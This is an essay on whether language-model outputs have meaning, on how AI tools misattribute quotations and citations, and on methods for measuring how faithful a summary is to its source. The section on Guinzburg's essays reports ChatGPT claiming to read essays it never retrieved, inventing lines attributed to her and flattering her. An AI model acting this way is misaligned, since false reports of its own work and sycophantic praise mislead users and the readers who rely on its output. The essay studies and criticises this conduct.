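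They argue that models do something similar. During training, the representations of "racket" near words like "tennis" and "serve" gradually move apart from those near "din" and "banging". When the model later generates "racket", its internal state selects one word or the other, and that word has its ordinary meaning. A wave that leaves lines of Wordsworth on a beach makes no such selection, so the lines aren't words. Similarly, a chess program's outputs are moves in chess even though the program doesn't intend to follow the rules.

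This theory doesn't need to appeal to Sita's intention to explain why her "bat" means the animal, because her mind selected the word for the animal. Hattiangadi and Schoubye might answer that selecting a word is what they mean by an implicit intention. That answer is hard to maintain in the quiz contestant's case, because she was thinking about cats when she selected the word "rats".

Pronouns are more difficult, since "she" can refer to almost any woman. Stone and Stojnić argue that rules of the language determine the referent here too. Readers find "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her" odd and take "her" to be a mistaken reference to Reagan, although Thatcher would make perfect sense. The sentence stays odd even if the speaker explains that "her" meant Thatcher. Stone and Stojnić infer that when two clauses run parallel, a rule makes the pronoun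 refer to whoever has the same position in the earlier clause. This is good evidence that the speaker's intention doesn't always determine what a pronoun refers to. But the example doesn't yet identify a rule that compares Malik with other five-year-olds, and they acknowledge that much of this program is unfinished.

Stone and Stojnić's treatment of "Marion Starlight" is less convincing. Suppose a friend plays the same game, has the revolutionary Paul Barras in mind, and misremembers his life so badly that the description fits Robespierre. Stone and Stojnić say that the friend's text is about Robespierre. Many people would say instead that it is a mistaken description of Barras, just as Lucy's remark is a mistaken claim about Peano.

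Others reach a similar conclusion by different routes. Green points out that he could say "Mbwa anabweka" ("the dog barks") without knowing any Swahili, and a listener could still check whether what he said was true. The philosopher J. L. Austin used the term "phatic act" for uttering words as belonging to a vocabulary and conforming to a grammar. Green argues that models do at least this, because they are sensitive to grammar, and that words in a phatic act keep their usual meaning. He therefore thinks an output can have linguistic meaning even if no speaker meant anything by it. Grindrod adds that a language has meanings before any particular user comes along, so a system can fail every test for having thoughts and still produce meaningful sentences.

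Stone and Stojnić hold that when a word seems to acquire a new meaning, people have coined a new word with the same spelling. If they are right, English has two verbs spelled "sanction". The supplier memo contains the one the manager selected, which means "penalize", though no reader could tell which verb it is. A model that has processed the memo's good results might select the other verb in its summary. The summary would then mean the opposite of the manager's sentence while repeating it letter for letter.

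### Designers' purposes and readers' make-believe

A thermostat that displays "The temperature is 70.3 F" has no intentions, but its display is true if the room is at that temperature, because its makers designed it to report temperatures. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* extends this reasoning to language models, which developers design to produce true and relevant answers. A bank's automatic emails are a closer comparison. If a father and son, both called Samuel, share an email account and a message arrives for "Samuel", the name refers to only one of them, though nobody at the bank was thinking of either. The general purposes of the people who set up the system are enough to settle which one. By contrast, if an exact duplicate of a language model came together by accident, without any training on human writing, its outputs would be neither true nor false.

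Stone and Stojnić agree that designers' purposes can give meaning to automated bank emails and weather forecasts, because engineers worked out in advance how those systems should put their data into words. But nobody worked out what a chatbot should refer to when it outputs "those pieces". Lederman and Mahowald raise another difficulty. Suppose two teams build the same model, one to measure how probable sentences are and the other to serve as a chatbot. If designers' purposes determine meaning, the same output means something when it comes from the chatbot and nothing when it comes from the measuring tool, which seems odd.

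A defender of the theory can accept that result, since a coin and a perfect forgery are also physically alike, yet only the coin is money. The theory also explains what has gone wrong when a summary misreports a memo. If developers designed the model to summarize accurately, the summary is false in the same way as a thermostat display stuck at 70 in a colder room.

Other philosophers focus on the reader. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, holds that outputs are literally meaningless but "fictionally meaningful". He relies on the philosopher Kendall Walton's account of make-believe, in which a prop is an object that determines what the players are to imagine. Children playing with a doll, for example, are to imagine a baby to look after. An object can be a prop whatever its maker intended, so an actor in a play can use a banana as the dagger that stabs Caesar. Mallory argues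 that a chatbot's text is also a prop, and that its user imagines a character has said something.

Mallory defends this view against the charge that people who talk to chatbots are deluded. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' remarks into questions. His secretary had watched him work on it for months, yet after a few exchanges she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum thought the program had produced delusions in normal people. Mallory thinks the secretary was more like someone who cries at the theater. If she had believed the program was a person, she would presumably have worried about switching it off at night.

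Make-believe can also teach people about the real world. Someone who hears that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot pretends that Italy is a boot and learns where Crotone is. According to Mallory, "Siri says that the film is on at 8pm" is literally false, because Siri says nothing, but the listener can still use it to work out when the film starts. Whether she should believe the start time depends on how reliable the system is, as with a pocket calculator.

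This account fits some users better than others. Mallory concedes that a person who argues online with a bot, thinking it is human, is mistaken, not playing a game. A board member may not know whether a person or a model wrote the summary she is reading, and she probably isn't aware of imagining anything. Mallory could say that she needs no more imagination than it takes to read a calculator. But then "make-believe" covers nearly any use of an instrument that displays words or numbers, and calling her reading make-believe explains less about what she is doing.

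### Whether a meaningful output can be false about its source

Suppose the memo had said outright that the board should penalize the supplier, but a model's summary read, "The memo recommends approving the supplier." The table shows whether that sentence says something false about the memo under each view of where the sentence's meaning comes from.

| Source of the output's meaning | Does the summary say something false about the memo? |
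|---|---|
| None, apart from ersatz meaning | No, because it says nothing |
| Inheritance from human writing | Yes |
| The rules of the language | Yes, whatever goes on inside the model |
| The designers' purposes | Yes, if they built the model to make statements |
| Readers' make-believe | Only within the make-believe |

Whichever answer is right, a board member who relies on the summary ends up with a false belief about the memo. The theories differ only on whether the words are false or the reader is mistaken to treat them as a statement.

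An output can inherit its meaning from human writing without repeating what the writers claimed. A photocopier preserves the author's claim along with the words and their order, but the name-swapping machine can change the claim. Every word of its output "Plato was born in 1564" comes from people who used it meaningfully, and the structure comes from a true sentence about Shakespeare, but none of those writers claimed that Plato was born in that year. Lederman and Mahowald say explicitly that a sentence can be intelligible without being true. It can also be intelligible without agreeing with any source. Hattiangadi and Schoubye make the related point that someone who copied out *Silent Spring* by hand carelessly enough would no longer preserve what Carson meant.

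So when a model's summary changes the manager's "penalize" to "approve", the new word may get its meaning from the thousands of people who have written "approve" and meant it. Their usage explains why the board can understand the summary, but it gives the board no reason to think that the manager recommended approval.

We can also apply the test for causal sensitivity to a different property, the manager's recommendation. We can give a model two memos that are identical except that one plainly recommends a penalty and the other plainly recommends approval. If the two summaries differ accordingly, the model is sensitive to what the manager recommended. If both report approval, perhaps because memos about punctual suppliers usually end that way, both summaries are intelligible but one misreports its memo.

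## What it takes for a model to misrepresent a source

If a model's summary turns the manager's "penalize" into "approve", the manager will complain that the model misrepresented the memo. The complaint could mean any of three things:

- The content of the summary differs from the content of the memo (a mismatch).
- The summary presents the differing content as the memo's own (a false attribution).
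- Somebody or something aimed to mislead the board about the memo (deception).

A text can contradict its source without misrepresenting it. Suppose the manager asks a model to rewrite the memo as a case for approval, to see how the other side might argue. The result contradicts the memo from start to finish, but it isn't a misrepresentation because nobody presents it as what the memo recommends. The same text would be a false attribution under the heading "Summary of the supplier memo". The attribution can also be implicit. A board member who presses a "summarize" button will take every sentence in the output as a report of the memo, even if the word "memo" never comes up.

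In everyday use, a model can misrepresent a source without intending to, just as a map can misrepresent a coastline without any intention on the mapmaker's part. But philosophers usually define deceiving people as intentionally causing them to believe something false, so a summarizer who makes an honest mistake deceives nobody. In a 2023 survey of deception by AI systems, Peter Park and colleagues use a looser definition that doesn't mention intentions, counting a system as deceptive if it systematically produces false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than truth. One garbled summary wouldn't meet that definition, but a steady tendency to flatter users might.

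### What each account of output meaning allows

If outputs have no literal meaning, as Hattiangadi and Schoubye think, a summary can't attribute anything to the manager. But even on their view, the words a model puts in quotation marks can fail to match the source. Anyone can check this with a search function, because it depends only on spelling.

If an output's words get their meaning from human writing or from the rules of the language, the output can still fail to match its source or falsely attribute a claim to it. But Stone and Stojnić distinguish what a chatbot's sentence means from whether the chatbot has asserted it, and they argue only that the sentence has a meaning. For example, a sentence in a grammar exercise can attribute an opinion to Napoleon without anyone asserting that he held it.

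If meaning comes from designers' purposes, the people behind a model can vouch for what it says. Stone and Stojnić report that some philosophers argue older text-generating systems speak as proxies for the people who build and run them. A bank, for example, can't disown a form letter that misstates a balance. Stone and Stojnić object that nobody plans a chatbot's sentences in this way. This is a good objection to the idea that engineers give the sentences their meaning, but a weaker one to holding the company responsible, since companies often answer for things they didn't plan in detail.

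According to the make-believe account, only a character in the user's game has misrepresented the manager. A person makes a real attribution by repeating the sentence outside the game.

None of these accounts implies that a model aims to mislead. According to Stone and Stojnić, however, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever hold that ChatGPT is a full cognitive agent with beliefs and desires. If Cappelen and Dever are right, a model could deceive people, but we would still need evidence that it had done so on a particular occasion. A false summary isn't enough to show this, because most false summaries by people are mistakes.

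"The model misrepresented her" could also be shorthand. Stone and Stojnić point out that people say "the test found" or "a search found" without meaning that tests have minds. The philosopher John Searle called this metaphorical attribution. We can check whether a complaint is shorthand by replacing "the model" with the name of a user, a reader or a company and asking whether the sentence is still true.

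### Guinzburg's essays

In June 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg published screenshots of a conversation with ChatGPT that Stone and Stojnić analyze at length. She wanted help choosing essays to send to a literary agent. When she asked how it would know which were best, ChatGPT generated a promise to read them as an editor or agent would. She sent a link to one, and it generated praise for "a stunning piece" without having retrieved the text.

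After sending more links and receiving more praise, Guinzburg asked whether the model was really reading the essays, since its last response hadn't mentioned Madonna or Instagram. The next response included an assurance that the model was reading every word, and it attributed to her a description of Instagram as "a collective adolescent breakdown", which she had never written. Her question had supplied both topics, and the response added invented lines about them.

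This was plainly a false attribution. Guinzburg was the best person to check it, and she caught it at once. The literary agent, pasting in the same links, would have had little reason to doubt the quotations.

It seems more accurate to say that the output contained a false attribution that no one asserted than to replace "the model" with a person or company. Guinzburg attributed nothing to herself, and nobody published the lines as hers. OpenAI ran the system, but presumably nobody there had any view about her essays.

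The chatbot's assurance about reading every word would have been a lie if a human assistant had given it. Stone and Stojnić instead attribute it to the way a chatbot generates likely text whether or not any evidence supports it, and to training on human ratings, which favors text that pleases the user. They do think the design is manipulative, because flattery and unrequested offers of help, such as the offer to draft Guinzburg's letter to the agent, encourage people to overrate the tool and keep using it. They would object even if the praise were true. The flattery also comes close to deception on the looser definition, since it is systematic and serves something other than truth. But it doesn't follow that anyone at OpenAI wanted Guinzburg to believe in lines she hadn't written.

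### Rosenbaum's book

Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth*, a nonfiction book about AI's effects on truth, came out in May 2026. Within days, The New York Times' *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up* listed several false or misattributed quotations from the book. Rosenbaum (2026) later reported that 26 quotations didn't hold up, in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*.

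The technology journalist Kara Swisher denied saying the words that Rosenbaum's book credited to her. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett said that two quotations credited to her weren't in the book Rosenbaum cited, and that they were also wrong, because she doesn't think emotions are reactions. Meredith Broussard, a professor at New York University, had said what Rosenbaum quoted, but on a radio show, not in the book he named.

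Rosenbaum told his readers that these people had said these things. He disclosed in the acknowledgments that he used ChatGPT and Claude, but readers of the Swisher quotation would still have been relying on his word that she said it. He took full responsibility and told the *Times* that he had "no intention of fabricating any viewpoints." If that is true, he made false attributions without meaning to deceive anyone, and "AI misrepresented Swisher" is largely shorthand for what Rosenbaum did with an AI tool's output.

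Rosenbaum later wrote that during editing the AI "felt it knew better" and "fixed" some quotations. His remark is weak evidence of the software's motives, but it shows that a quotation an author has checked in one draft may be wrong in the next. He also asked ChatGPT to clarify OpenAI's position on truth, and printed a sentence from the answer with the credit "ChatGPT, OpenAI". To find out a company's position, one has to consult its officers or documents rather than its chatbot.

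Many people could have checked the book, which went through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes. According to Rosenbaum, obvious errors such as dead links were easy to catch, but some that read smoothly stayed in the book. A text message to Swisher would have been enough to catch the error involving her.

### Richardson's citation

According to Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026), the editor in chief of *Disability Studies Quarterly* emailed Sarah Richardson, a historian of science at Harvard, on March 31 to tell her that one of the journal's articles had falsely cited her and five other scholars. The editor apologized and said the journal had retracted the article.

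An invented citation makes a claim even if it contains no quotation or summary. According to a research letter in *The Lancet*, quoted in Currier (2026), every reference "implicitly asserts that a verifiable source exists and supports the claims". Whoever wrote the article containing the citation made that assertion to readers, and the journal passed it on. When the cited work doesn't exist, there is no text to misrepresent, but the citation is still false about the scholar, who didn't write the work it credits to her.

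The article's writer, referees and editors could all have looked up the reference. Richardson could have recognized the mistake immediately, but she had no particular reason to read the article. She suspects that most invented citations are never discovered. They aren't rare, either. *One in 277 PubMed-Indexed Papers In 2026 Shows Fabricated References, Says Analysis* (Price, 2026) reports on an audit that found them in about one in 277 biomedical papers early in the year.

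A paper in a Springer Nature journal cited a nonexistent *Nature* article and attributed it to a cofounder of Retraction Watch, a news site that covers retractions. The reference was still there a year later, according to the site's *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn’t updated article with fake reference* (2026). In *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation*, Williamson followed an article attributed to him, which he never wrote, through the papers that cite it. A model may have invented the reference, but every scholar who copied it from another paper repeated the false attribution without needing a model.

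In all these cases people seem to have been careless, not deceitful. Columbia Journalism Review's *When the pink slime researchers become the pink slime* describes a clearer case of deception. A website credited the journalism scholar Emily Bell with remarks she never made, in an article bylined "John M. Anderson", who had supposedly worked for the *Washington Post* and Politico. The real journalist with that name and history has no connection with the site. Whoever chose the byline presumably wanted readers to trust the article, and that person had this aim even if a model wrote every word.

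### False quotation and loose paraphrase

Rosenbaum's book quoted Lee McIntyre, a philosopher who writes about post-truth politics, on the use of falsehood "to displace truth as a societal value". McIntyre told the *Times* that he had never, to his knowledge, used the phrase "societal value". But he found the idea consistent with his work and thought someone could say this about it as a paraphrase, "without the quotation marks".

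The *Times* had made the same kind of mistake a month before it exposed Rosenbaum's. Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre* recounts that on April 14 the newspaper quoted Poilievre, the leader of Canada's Conservatives, calling politicians who switched parties "turncoats". It corrected the article on May 1. According to the editors' note, reproduced in Willison (2026), the remark was a summary of his views that "A.I. rendered as a quotation". The summary may have been fair, but readers who judged Poilievre for using the insult were judging him for a word that software had generated.

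A writer who paraphrases a source claims that it said something to this effect. A writer who quotes it also claims that these were its exact words, and readers use those words as evidence. If a summary quotes the manager's sentence, a board member can notice that "sanction" has two senses and ask which one the manager meant. If the summary paraphrases the sentence, the summarizer has already chosen a sense, and she doesn't know that the original was ambiguous. When a quotation is false, reading it carefully misleads her further, because she draws conclusions from words the source never used.

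A quotation is also easier to judge than a paraphrase, because checking its wording doesn't require a theory of meaning. Intentionalists and their opponents disagree about whether "The memo recommends approving the supplier" is accurate, but they would all reject a summary that put "approve" in quotation marks, because the word isn't in the memo.

A paraphrase can also misrepresent a source. The sentences attributed to Barrett would have misrepresented her even without quotation marks, because she rejects the claims in them. This counts against the sociologist Steve Fuller's suggestion, in Rosenbaum's MediaPost column *Steve Fuller And The Trouble With Truth* (2026), that AI's mixing of quotations "might end up producing something that effectively is the truth". Perhaps it did in McIntyre's case, if the truth in question is about politics, but McIntyre still didn't say those words.

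Using quotation marks only for a speaker's exact words is a convention, and it hasn't always held. Thucydides warned readers of his history that he had composed its speeches to suit the occasion, while keeping to the general sense of what the speakers said. A chatbot company might argue that by warning users about errors, it has likewise told them not to assume that the chatbot's quotations are exact. That could be a fair defense inside the chat window, but if a user copies a quotation into a newspaper, the newspaper's readers don't see the warning.

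Publishers take the modern convention seriously. The technology site Ars Technica retracted an article containing quotations that an AI tool had invented, and its *Editor’s Note* (2026) called the episode a serious failure of the site's standards. Retraction Watch's *University press removes book about intelligent design for misquoting ID proponent* (2026) reports that New York University Press went further and pulled every copy of a book whose author had falsely quoted another scholar.

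### Developers, deployers and users

A developer trains the model, a deployer builds it into a product, and a user asks for an output and decides how to use it. OpenAI both develops and deploys ChatGPT. The fairest way to divide responsibility is probably by what each party controls and can reasonably check.

A user who publishes an output under her own name makes its claims her own, and can compare them with the source first. The *Times* wrote in its note that the reporter should have checked, and Rosenbaum wrote of his false quotations, "I should have caught them." OECD's *Nonfiction Book on AI Contains Fabricated Quotes Generated by AI Tools* (2026), an AI-generated database entry that doesn't represent the organization's official views, instead attributes the quotations to a malfunction of ChatGPT and Claude. The two explanations are compatible, since the tools produced the quotations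 and Rosenbaum published them. But "malfunction" is a slightly odd word, because a chatbot generates accurate and invented quotations by the same process.

Users can't always check a model's output themselves. A board member asks for a summary because she has no time to read the memo, so a company that sells summaries can't fairly reply that she should have read it. Guinzburg could check the quotations, but she couldn't see whether ChatGPT had opened her links. Software can record whether a link was opened, but only the developer or deployer could have made sure she found out. A deployer can also use software to search the source for each quotation before displaying it. Developers control the training, including how far it rewards pleasing answers over accurate ones.

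In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, which requires carelessness but no intent to mislead. A customer had relied on an answer from the airline's chatbot that he could claim a bereavement discount after traveling, although the airline's policy page ruled this out. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

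*Walters v. OpenAI* (2025) had the opposite outcome. A journalist asked ChatGPT to summarize a legal complaint, and the output included an embezzlement accusation against a radio host, Mark Walters, that the complaint didn't contain. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the journalist had seen warnings about errors and hadn't believed the summary. He could also consult the complaint itself. Air Canada's customer, by contrast, had no reason to think that one part of the airline's website was less reliable than another.

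### Authors' moral rights

The Berne Convention, the main international treaty on copyright, gives authors some legal protection. Since 1928 it has provided for two "moral rights", which an author keeps even after selling the copyright. The right of attribution lets her claim authorship of her work. The right of integrity lets her object to any distortion or other derogatory treatment of the work that would harm her honor or reputation.

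These rights cover less of the problem than their names suggest. The right of attribution protects an author's claim to what she wrote, but Swisher complained that a book credited her with something she hadn't said. Some countries, including Britain, have a separate right against false attribution, but the convention doesn't require one, and it may not cover a sentence or two. The right of integrity would apply if a publisher had a model rewrite an essay badly and issued the result under the author's name. It less clearly covers a short, inaccurate summary, which leaves the essay unchanged and may not damage anyone's reputation.

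National laws narrow the rights further. The United States joined the convention in 1989, but its copyright statute expressly grants these rights only for certain works of visual art. British authors can waive theirs, and British employees have little power to object to changes their employer authorizes. Contacting the board would therefore help a manager who wrote a memo at work more than suing would.

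## What fidelity to a source requires

Every summary leaves something out and every paraphrase changes the words, so omission and rewording are not misrepresentations in themselves. Reports like "Galileo said that the earth moves" can help us tell harmless changes from harmful ones, because people make and judge such reports every day and philosophers of language have tried to work out what makes them true.

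### Samesaying

Galileo spoke Italian and never uttered the English words "the earth moves", but the report "Galileo said that the earth moves" can still be true. The American philosopher Donald Davidson explained how in *On Saying That* (1968). He took "that" to point forward to the reporter's next words, as if the report were two sentences: "Galileo said that. The earth moves." The reporter speaks the second sentence in her own voice, with its ordinary English meaning. The report is true if something Galileo uttered had the same import as her second sentence, which makes the two of them "samesayers".

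On this account, a reporter is responsible for what her own words mean when she uses them, so she can misreport a speaker by repeating him exactly. Davidson imagines a man who says there is a hippopotamus in the refrigerator. Under questioning, the man adds that it is roundish, has a wrinkled skin and costs a dime, and that he squeezes two or three for breakfast. By then he plainly means an orange, and it would be false to report that he said there was a hippopotamus. Davidson thought that partway through such a conversation, no fact determines whether the man has strange beliefs or a strange vocabulary. He concluded that if there is one correct report of a remark, there are other correct reports, which needn't be synonymous with the first.

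Biro (2021), in *What Galileo Said*, objects that the two-sentence version can't handle tense. If a memo from March contains the words "costs are falling" and a reporter repeats them in December, the reporter is talking about December. English normally avoids this by shifting the verb, as in "The manager said that costs were falling", but a free-standing second sentence can't shift in that way. Whether or not this undermines Davidson's analysis of the grammar, a summarizer can easily make the same mistake by keeping the source's present tense.

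Davidson used samesaying to explain the logical form of reports and deliberately left the idea unanalyzed, so he gave no rule for how closely a report has to match the original.

### Why there is more than one good report

Many philosophers assumed that in a faithful report, the clause after "said that" must mean just what the speaker's sentence literally meant. *On an Alleged Connection between Indirect Speech and Theory of Meaning* (Cappelen and Lepore, 1997) collects everyday reports that break this rule. A president describes his economic program at length, and a journalist reports, "Clinton says he'll cut taxes." François says that chartreuse is Maria's favorite color, and a reporter whose listener doesn't know the word points to a dress and says, "François said that the color of that dress is Maria's favorite." Neither report has the same literal meaning as the original, but most people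 would accept both.

A report can also match the literal content of what someone said and still be wrong. If Benson tells his class that a fortnight is two weeks, it would usually be a mistake to report that Benson said two weeks are two weeks. If someone leaves a dreadful lecture and says with heavy sarcasm, "That was, like, really good", reporting that she said it was really good would be a bad answer to "What did the audience think?"

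Cappelen and Lepore explain this by the purpose of reporting. A reporter wants to tell a particular audience something about a particular remark, so she considers what the speaker intended and what her listeners already know. If George says that John is leaving for Berkeley next week, she can tell someone who needs a ride to northern California that John is going there, but a friend who wants to write to John needs to know that he is going to Berkeley.

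Two replies appeared in *Mind and Language*. *What is meant by 'what is said'?* argues that the old assumption is quite plausible if "saying" is used roughly in Grice's sense, which excludes what a speaker only implies. *Semantic theory and indirect speech* (1998) defends a narrower principle, about what somebody *literally* says by speaking literally. Cappelen and Lepore had already answered that, in ordinary English, someone who asks whether that is "literally" what she said is asking for her exact words.

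One of Cappelen and Lepore's examples shows why the distinction matters to a summarizer. Somebody asks a professor whether Alice passed her exam, and the professor answers, "I didn't fail any students." They accept the report "The professor said Alice passed." But if Alice never took the exam, the professor's answer was true, though perhaps evasive, and the report makes it look like a lie. "The professor indicated that Alice passed" would have been safer and is hardly any longer.

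All this suggests that a summary is faithful if reasonable readers who rely on it for its purpose don't come away with a false belief about what the source says. This standard allows for several good summaries of one document, but a summary can fail it even if every word can be traced to the source. The standard doesn't settle what counts as "what the source says", so theories of meaning still matter in cases like the supplier memo.

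Careful people will sometimes disagree about how to apply a standard that mentions purpose. Park, Yang and Vaniushkina (2026), in *What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?*, had models retell news articles from the viewpoint of an assigned narrator, such as a victim or a neutral observer. Other models then judged whether the narrator's viewpoint warranted each change. A victim can leave out what she couldn't have known, for example, but no viewpoint justifies leaving out who committed a crime. The three researchers relabeled 50 cases on which the model judges had disagreed. They were unanimous in four out of ten cases where the judges had disagreed about whether a distortion was present, but in only one out of ten where the judges had disagreed about whether the viewpoint warranted it. These cases were deliberately hard, so most summaries should be easier to judge.

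### What a report can lose

A report can preserve or lose at least eight things:

- Wording, as when a summary of the supplier memo replaces "sanction" with "approve".
- Literal content, as when somebody says he bought shoes and then ate lunch, and the report mentions only the shoes.
- Implied content, as when a report of "I have to work" leaves out that Bill was answering an invitation to the cinema.
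- Strength, as when "possible pneumonia" becomes "pneumonia", an example from Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*.
- Scope, as when a finding about adults becomes a finding about everyone.
- Attribution to others, as when "Police said he was armed" becomes "He was armed". Park and colleagues call this "claim laundering".
- Emphasis, as when a summary gives a trial's one good result three sentences and its four bad ones a subordinate clause.
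- Stance, as when a summary of Swift's *A Modest Proposal* reports that he wanted the poor to sell their children as food.

Keeping one of these can mean losing another. If a written report quotes the sarcastic remark about the lecture exactly, it loses the speaker's stance, because only her tone of voice conveyed it. A report that she disliked the lecture keeps the stance but loses the wording.

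Which losses matter depends on what the reader will do with the summary. A lawyer checking a contract may need the exact wording, while somebody deciding whether to see a film probably needs only a reviewer's stance. In factual documents, the most worrying losses are changes to a claim's strength or scope, because they are hard to notice when the summary stays on the same subject and often uses nearly the same words.

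### Three summaries of a drug trial

Suppose the source is this invented passage: "In a trial of 120 adults with mild insomnia, those given the drug fell asleep 9 minutes sooner. This may not hold in severe cases."

A broad summary might read, "People with insomnia fall asleep 9 minutes sooner on the drug." It gets the number and the direction of the effect right, but it extends a result from one group of adults with mild insomnia to everyone with insomnia. Changing "fell" to "fall" adds to the error by presenting one trial's result as a general truth about the drug. Somebody with severe insomnia could buy the drug because of this summary, though the source included a warning about cases like hers. The drug may work for her, but the summary would still be unfaithful because that claim isn't in the source.

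Another summary turns the hedge into a denial: "In a trial, adults with mild insomnia fell asleep 9 minutes sooner on the drug. It does not work in severe cases." This keeps the scope and covers both of the source's sentences. But "may not hold" leaves the question open and "does not work" closes it. Du and colleagues, who study how models handle doctors' uncertainty, sort expressions about a diagnosis into five levels:

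- certainly absent
- probable
- possible
- unresolved
- mentioned only as something to check

If we apply their scale to the claim that the drug works in severe cases, the claim is unresolved in the source but certainly absent in the summary. A doctor who relied on the summary might rule out the drug for a patient with a severe case, even though the trial provided no evidence about such patients.

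A sound summary would be, "In a trial, adults with mild insomnia fell asleep 9 minutes sooner on the drug. The result may not apply to severe cases." It omits the number of participants, which most patients don't need. An insurer deciding whether to pay for the drug would want that number, because a trial of 120 people is small. A statistician might also object to "on the drug", because people who are given a drug in a trial don't always take it. So the summary is sound for patients but somewhat thin for insurers and statisticians. Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, accounts for such differences in a test of clinical trial summaries by using separate instructions for doctors, patients and insurers. The instructions stress plain language and a fair comparison of risks and benefits for patients, and the main result and its statistical significance for insurers.

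### How "faithfulness" became a measurement

Researchers used to score a machine's summary mainly by its overlap with one that a person had written. ROUGE, the most popular such measure, counts shared words and phrases, which makes it a poor guide to fidelity. If the person had written the sound summary of the drug trial, the summary with the denial would still score well, because the two share nearly all their words.

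*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, by Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), did much to establish the present vocabulary. They asked trained annotators to mark every part of a summary that its source, a BBC news article, didn't support. They called these parts "hallucinations" and divided them into two kinds. An intrinsic hallucination, such as "It does not work in severe cases," misuses material from the source. An extrinsic hallucination adds material that isn't in the source, such as the name of the company that ran the drug trial. A summary with neither kind is faithful, but an unfaithful summary can still be factual if what it adds is true.

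Maynez and colleagues favored additions to a summary if they are accurate and make it better, as when one system correctly supplied the year of a London mayoral election that the article had left out. Their annotators also checked the one-sentence summaries that BBC journalists had written for the same articles, and found that about 77 percent contained something the article didn't support. The journalists had written these sentences to introduce the articles and included facts that they didn't repeat below. A reader of the page would have taken such a sentence as part of the story, but it would mislead her if it appeared under the heading "Summary of the article".

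Finally, they compared several automatic measures with the annotators' verdicts. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, a measure of entailment scored highest, at 0.43, and ROUGE scored at most 0.20.

### Entailment checking

A text entails a sentence if the sentence must be true whenever the text is. Researchers train a classifier, usually a much smaller model than a chatbot, on pairs of texts that people have labeled as entailment, contradiction or neither. To score a summary, the classifier estimates the probability that the source entails each sentence of the summary. In Williams's version, a sentence passes if its probability is above 0.5, and the summary's score is the share of its sentences that pass. *PrefixNLI* (2025) uses the same share, with a yes or no for each sentence.

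The table applies this to the drug trial, with made-up probabilities of the kind that a good classifier ought to give.

| Summary | Probability for each sentence | Sentences that pass | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 0.30 | 0 of 1 | 0 |
| With the denial | 0.96, 0.10 | 1 of 2 | 0.5 |
| Sound | 0.96, 0.92 | 2 of 2 | 1 |

The method ranks the top summaries correctly, but its scores are less meaningful than they seem. If the summary with the denial joined its two sentences into one with "but", its score would fall from 0.5 to 0 with no change in meaning. Existing measures have similar problems. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) rewrote summaries without changing their meaning and found that the scores of all six measures it tested changed to some degree.

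It also matters that the classifier tests for entailment and not just for the absence of contradiction. The summary "It does not work in severe cases" doesn't contradict the source, because the source leaves open that the result may not hold in those cases. A check for contradictions alone would pass all three summaries.

The measure's largest weakness is that it misses omissions. A summary that only copies the source's first sentence scores 1, because the source entails it, but it leaves out the warning about severe cases. Maynez and colleagues noticed that anyone could game the measure this way and advised using it together with a comparison to a human summary. *CHI* (2026) criticizes MiniCheck, a popular entailment checker, for the same weakness and deducts points for content that appears in a reference summary but not in the machine's. This works only when someone has already written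 a good summary, in which case most readers don't need another.

Classifiers also favor copying because a paraphrased sentence often draws on several sentences of the source, no single one of which strongly entails it. In *Where did you get that?*, B, Conroy and colleagues (2025) found that the entailment measure SummaC consistently scored extracts higher than paraphrases. They warn that a low score doesn't mean the paraphrase is bad. A developer who trained a model to raise such scores might therefore get summaries that copy more but are no better.

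Real classifiers also don't reliably apply the definition. When Williams compared entailment scores with one annotator's ratings of 51 summaries, the scores were essentially unrelated to the number of unsupported claims the annotator found. Williams's explanation is that a plausible claim can score normally if nothing in the source conflicts with it. That is a fault in the classifier, since a source doesn't entail every claim it doesn't contradict. The result is only suggestive, because the sample was small and had a single annotator.

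### Model judges

Researchers can use a large language model instead of a small classifier, giving it the source, the summary and instructions, and asking for a verdict. The instructions are often a checklist. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested a checklist for summaries of conversations. Its checks include whether the summary preserves the degree of certainty people expressed, and whether it preserves conditions, qualifiers and exceptions. A summary passes only if it passes every check.

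In the drug trial example, the broad summary would fail the check on qualifiers, and the denial would fail the check on certainty. The sound summary would pass both. But it would fail if someone added the check "Does the summary give the number of participants?" Whether it should fail depends on whether the reader is a patient or an insurer, which the judge can't determine unless the instructions specify the reader.

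Asgari and colleagues found that the checklist matters far more than the model that applies it. In their main experiment, models graded security reports. The models passed 96 to 98 percent of the correct reports when using checks written by a person, but only 2 to 8 percent when using checks written by a model, mostly because the model-written checks required things nobody had asked for, such as advice on fixing the problem. Three judge models agreed within a few points. Without a checklist, one judge passed every report that had missed an important finding, because its instructions didn't mention completeness.

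A well-designed checklist can in principle cover all eight items listed above, which no other method here does. In a study by Asgari and colleagues, a model revised a checklist for conversation summaries, adding checks for misleading omissions and for sarcasm and jokes, and tightening several others. The judge then passed 55 percent of the summaries that people had labeled consistent, down from 78 percent. Part of the reason is that wrongful failures add up across checks. If each of ten checks wrongly fails 5 percent of good summaries, and the mistakes are independent, only about 60 percent of good summaries pass all ten (0.95^10).

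Studies disagree about how far to trust the judges. *PrefixNLI* cites earlier work in which their verdicts correlated strongly with people's. But *Real-World Summarization* (2025) tested them on short hotel descriptions, found them unreliable on fidelity, and preferred entailment and simple statistics. In *Averaging Bias* (2026), an annotator labeled 492 sentences from summaries. The most accurate judge disagreed with the annotator on 10 to 14 percent of them, depending on the collection, and the least accurate disagreed on up to 29 percent.

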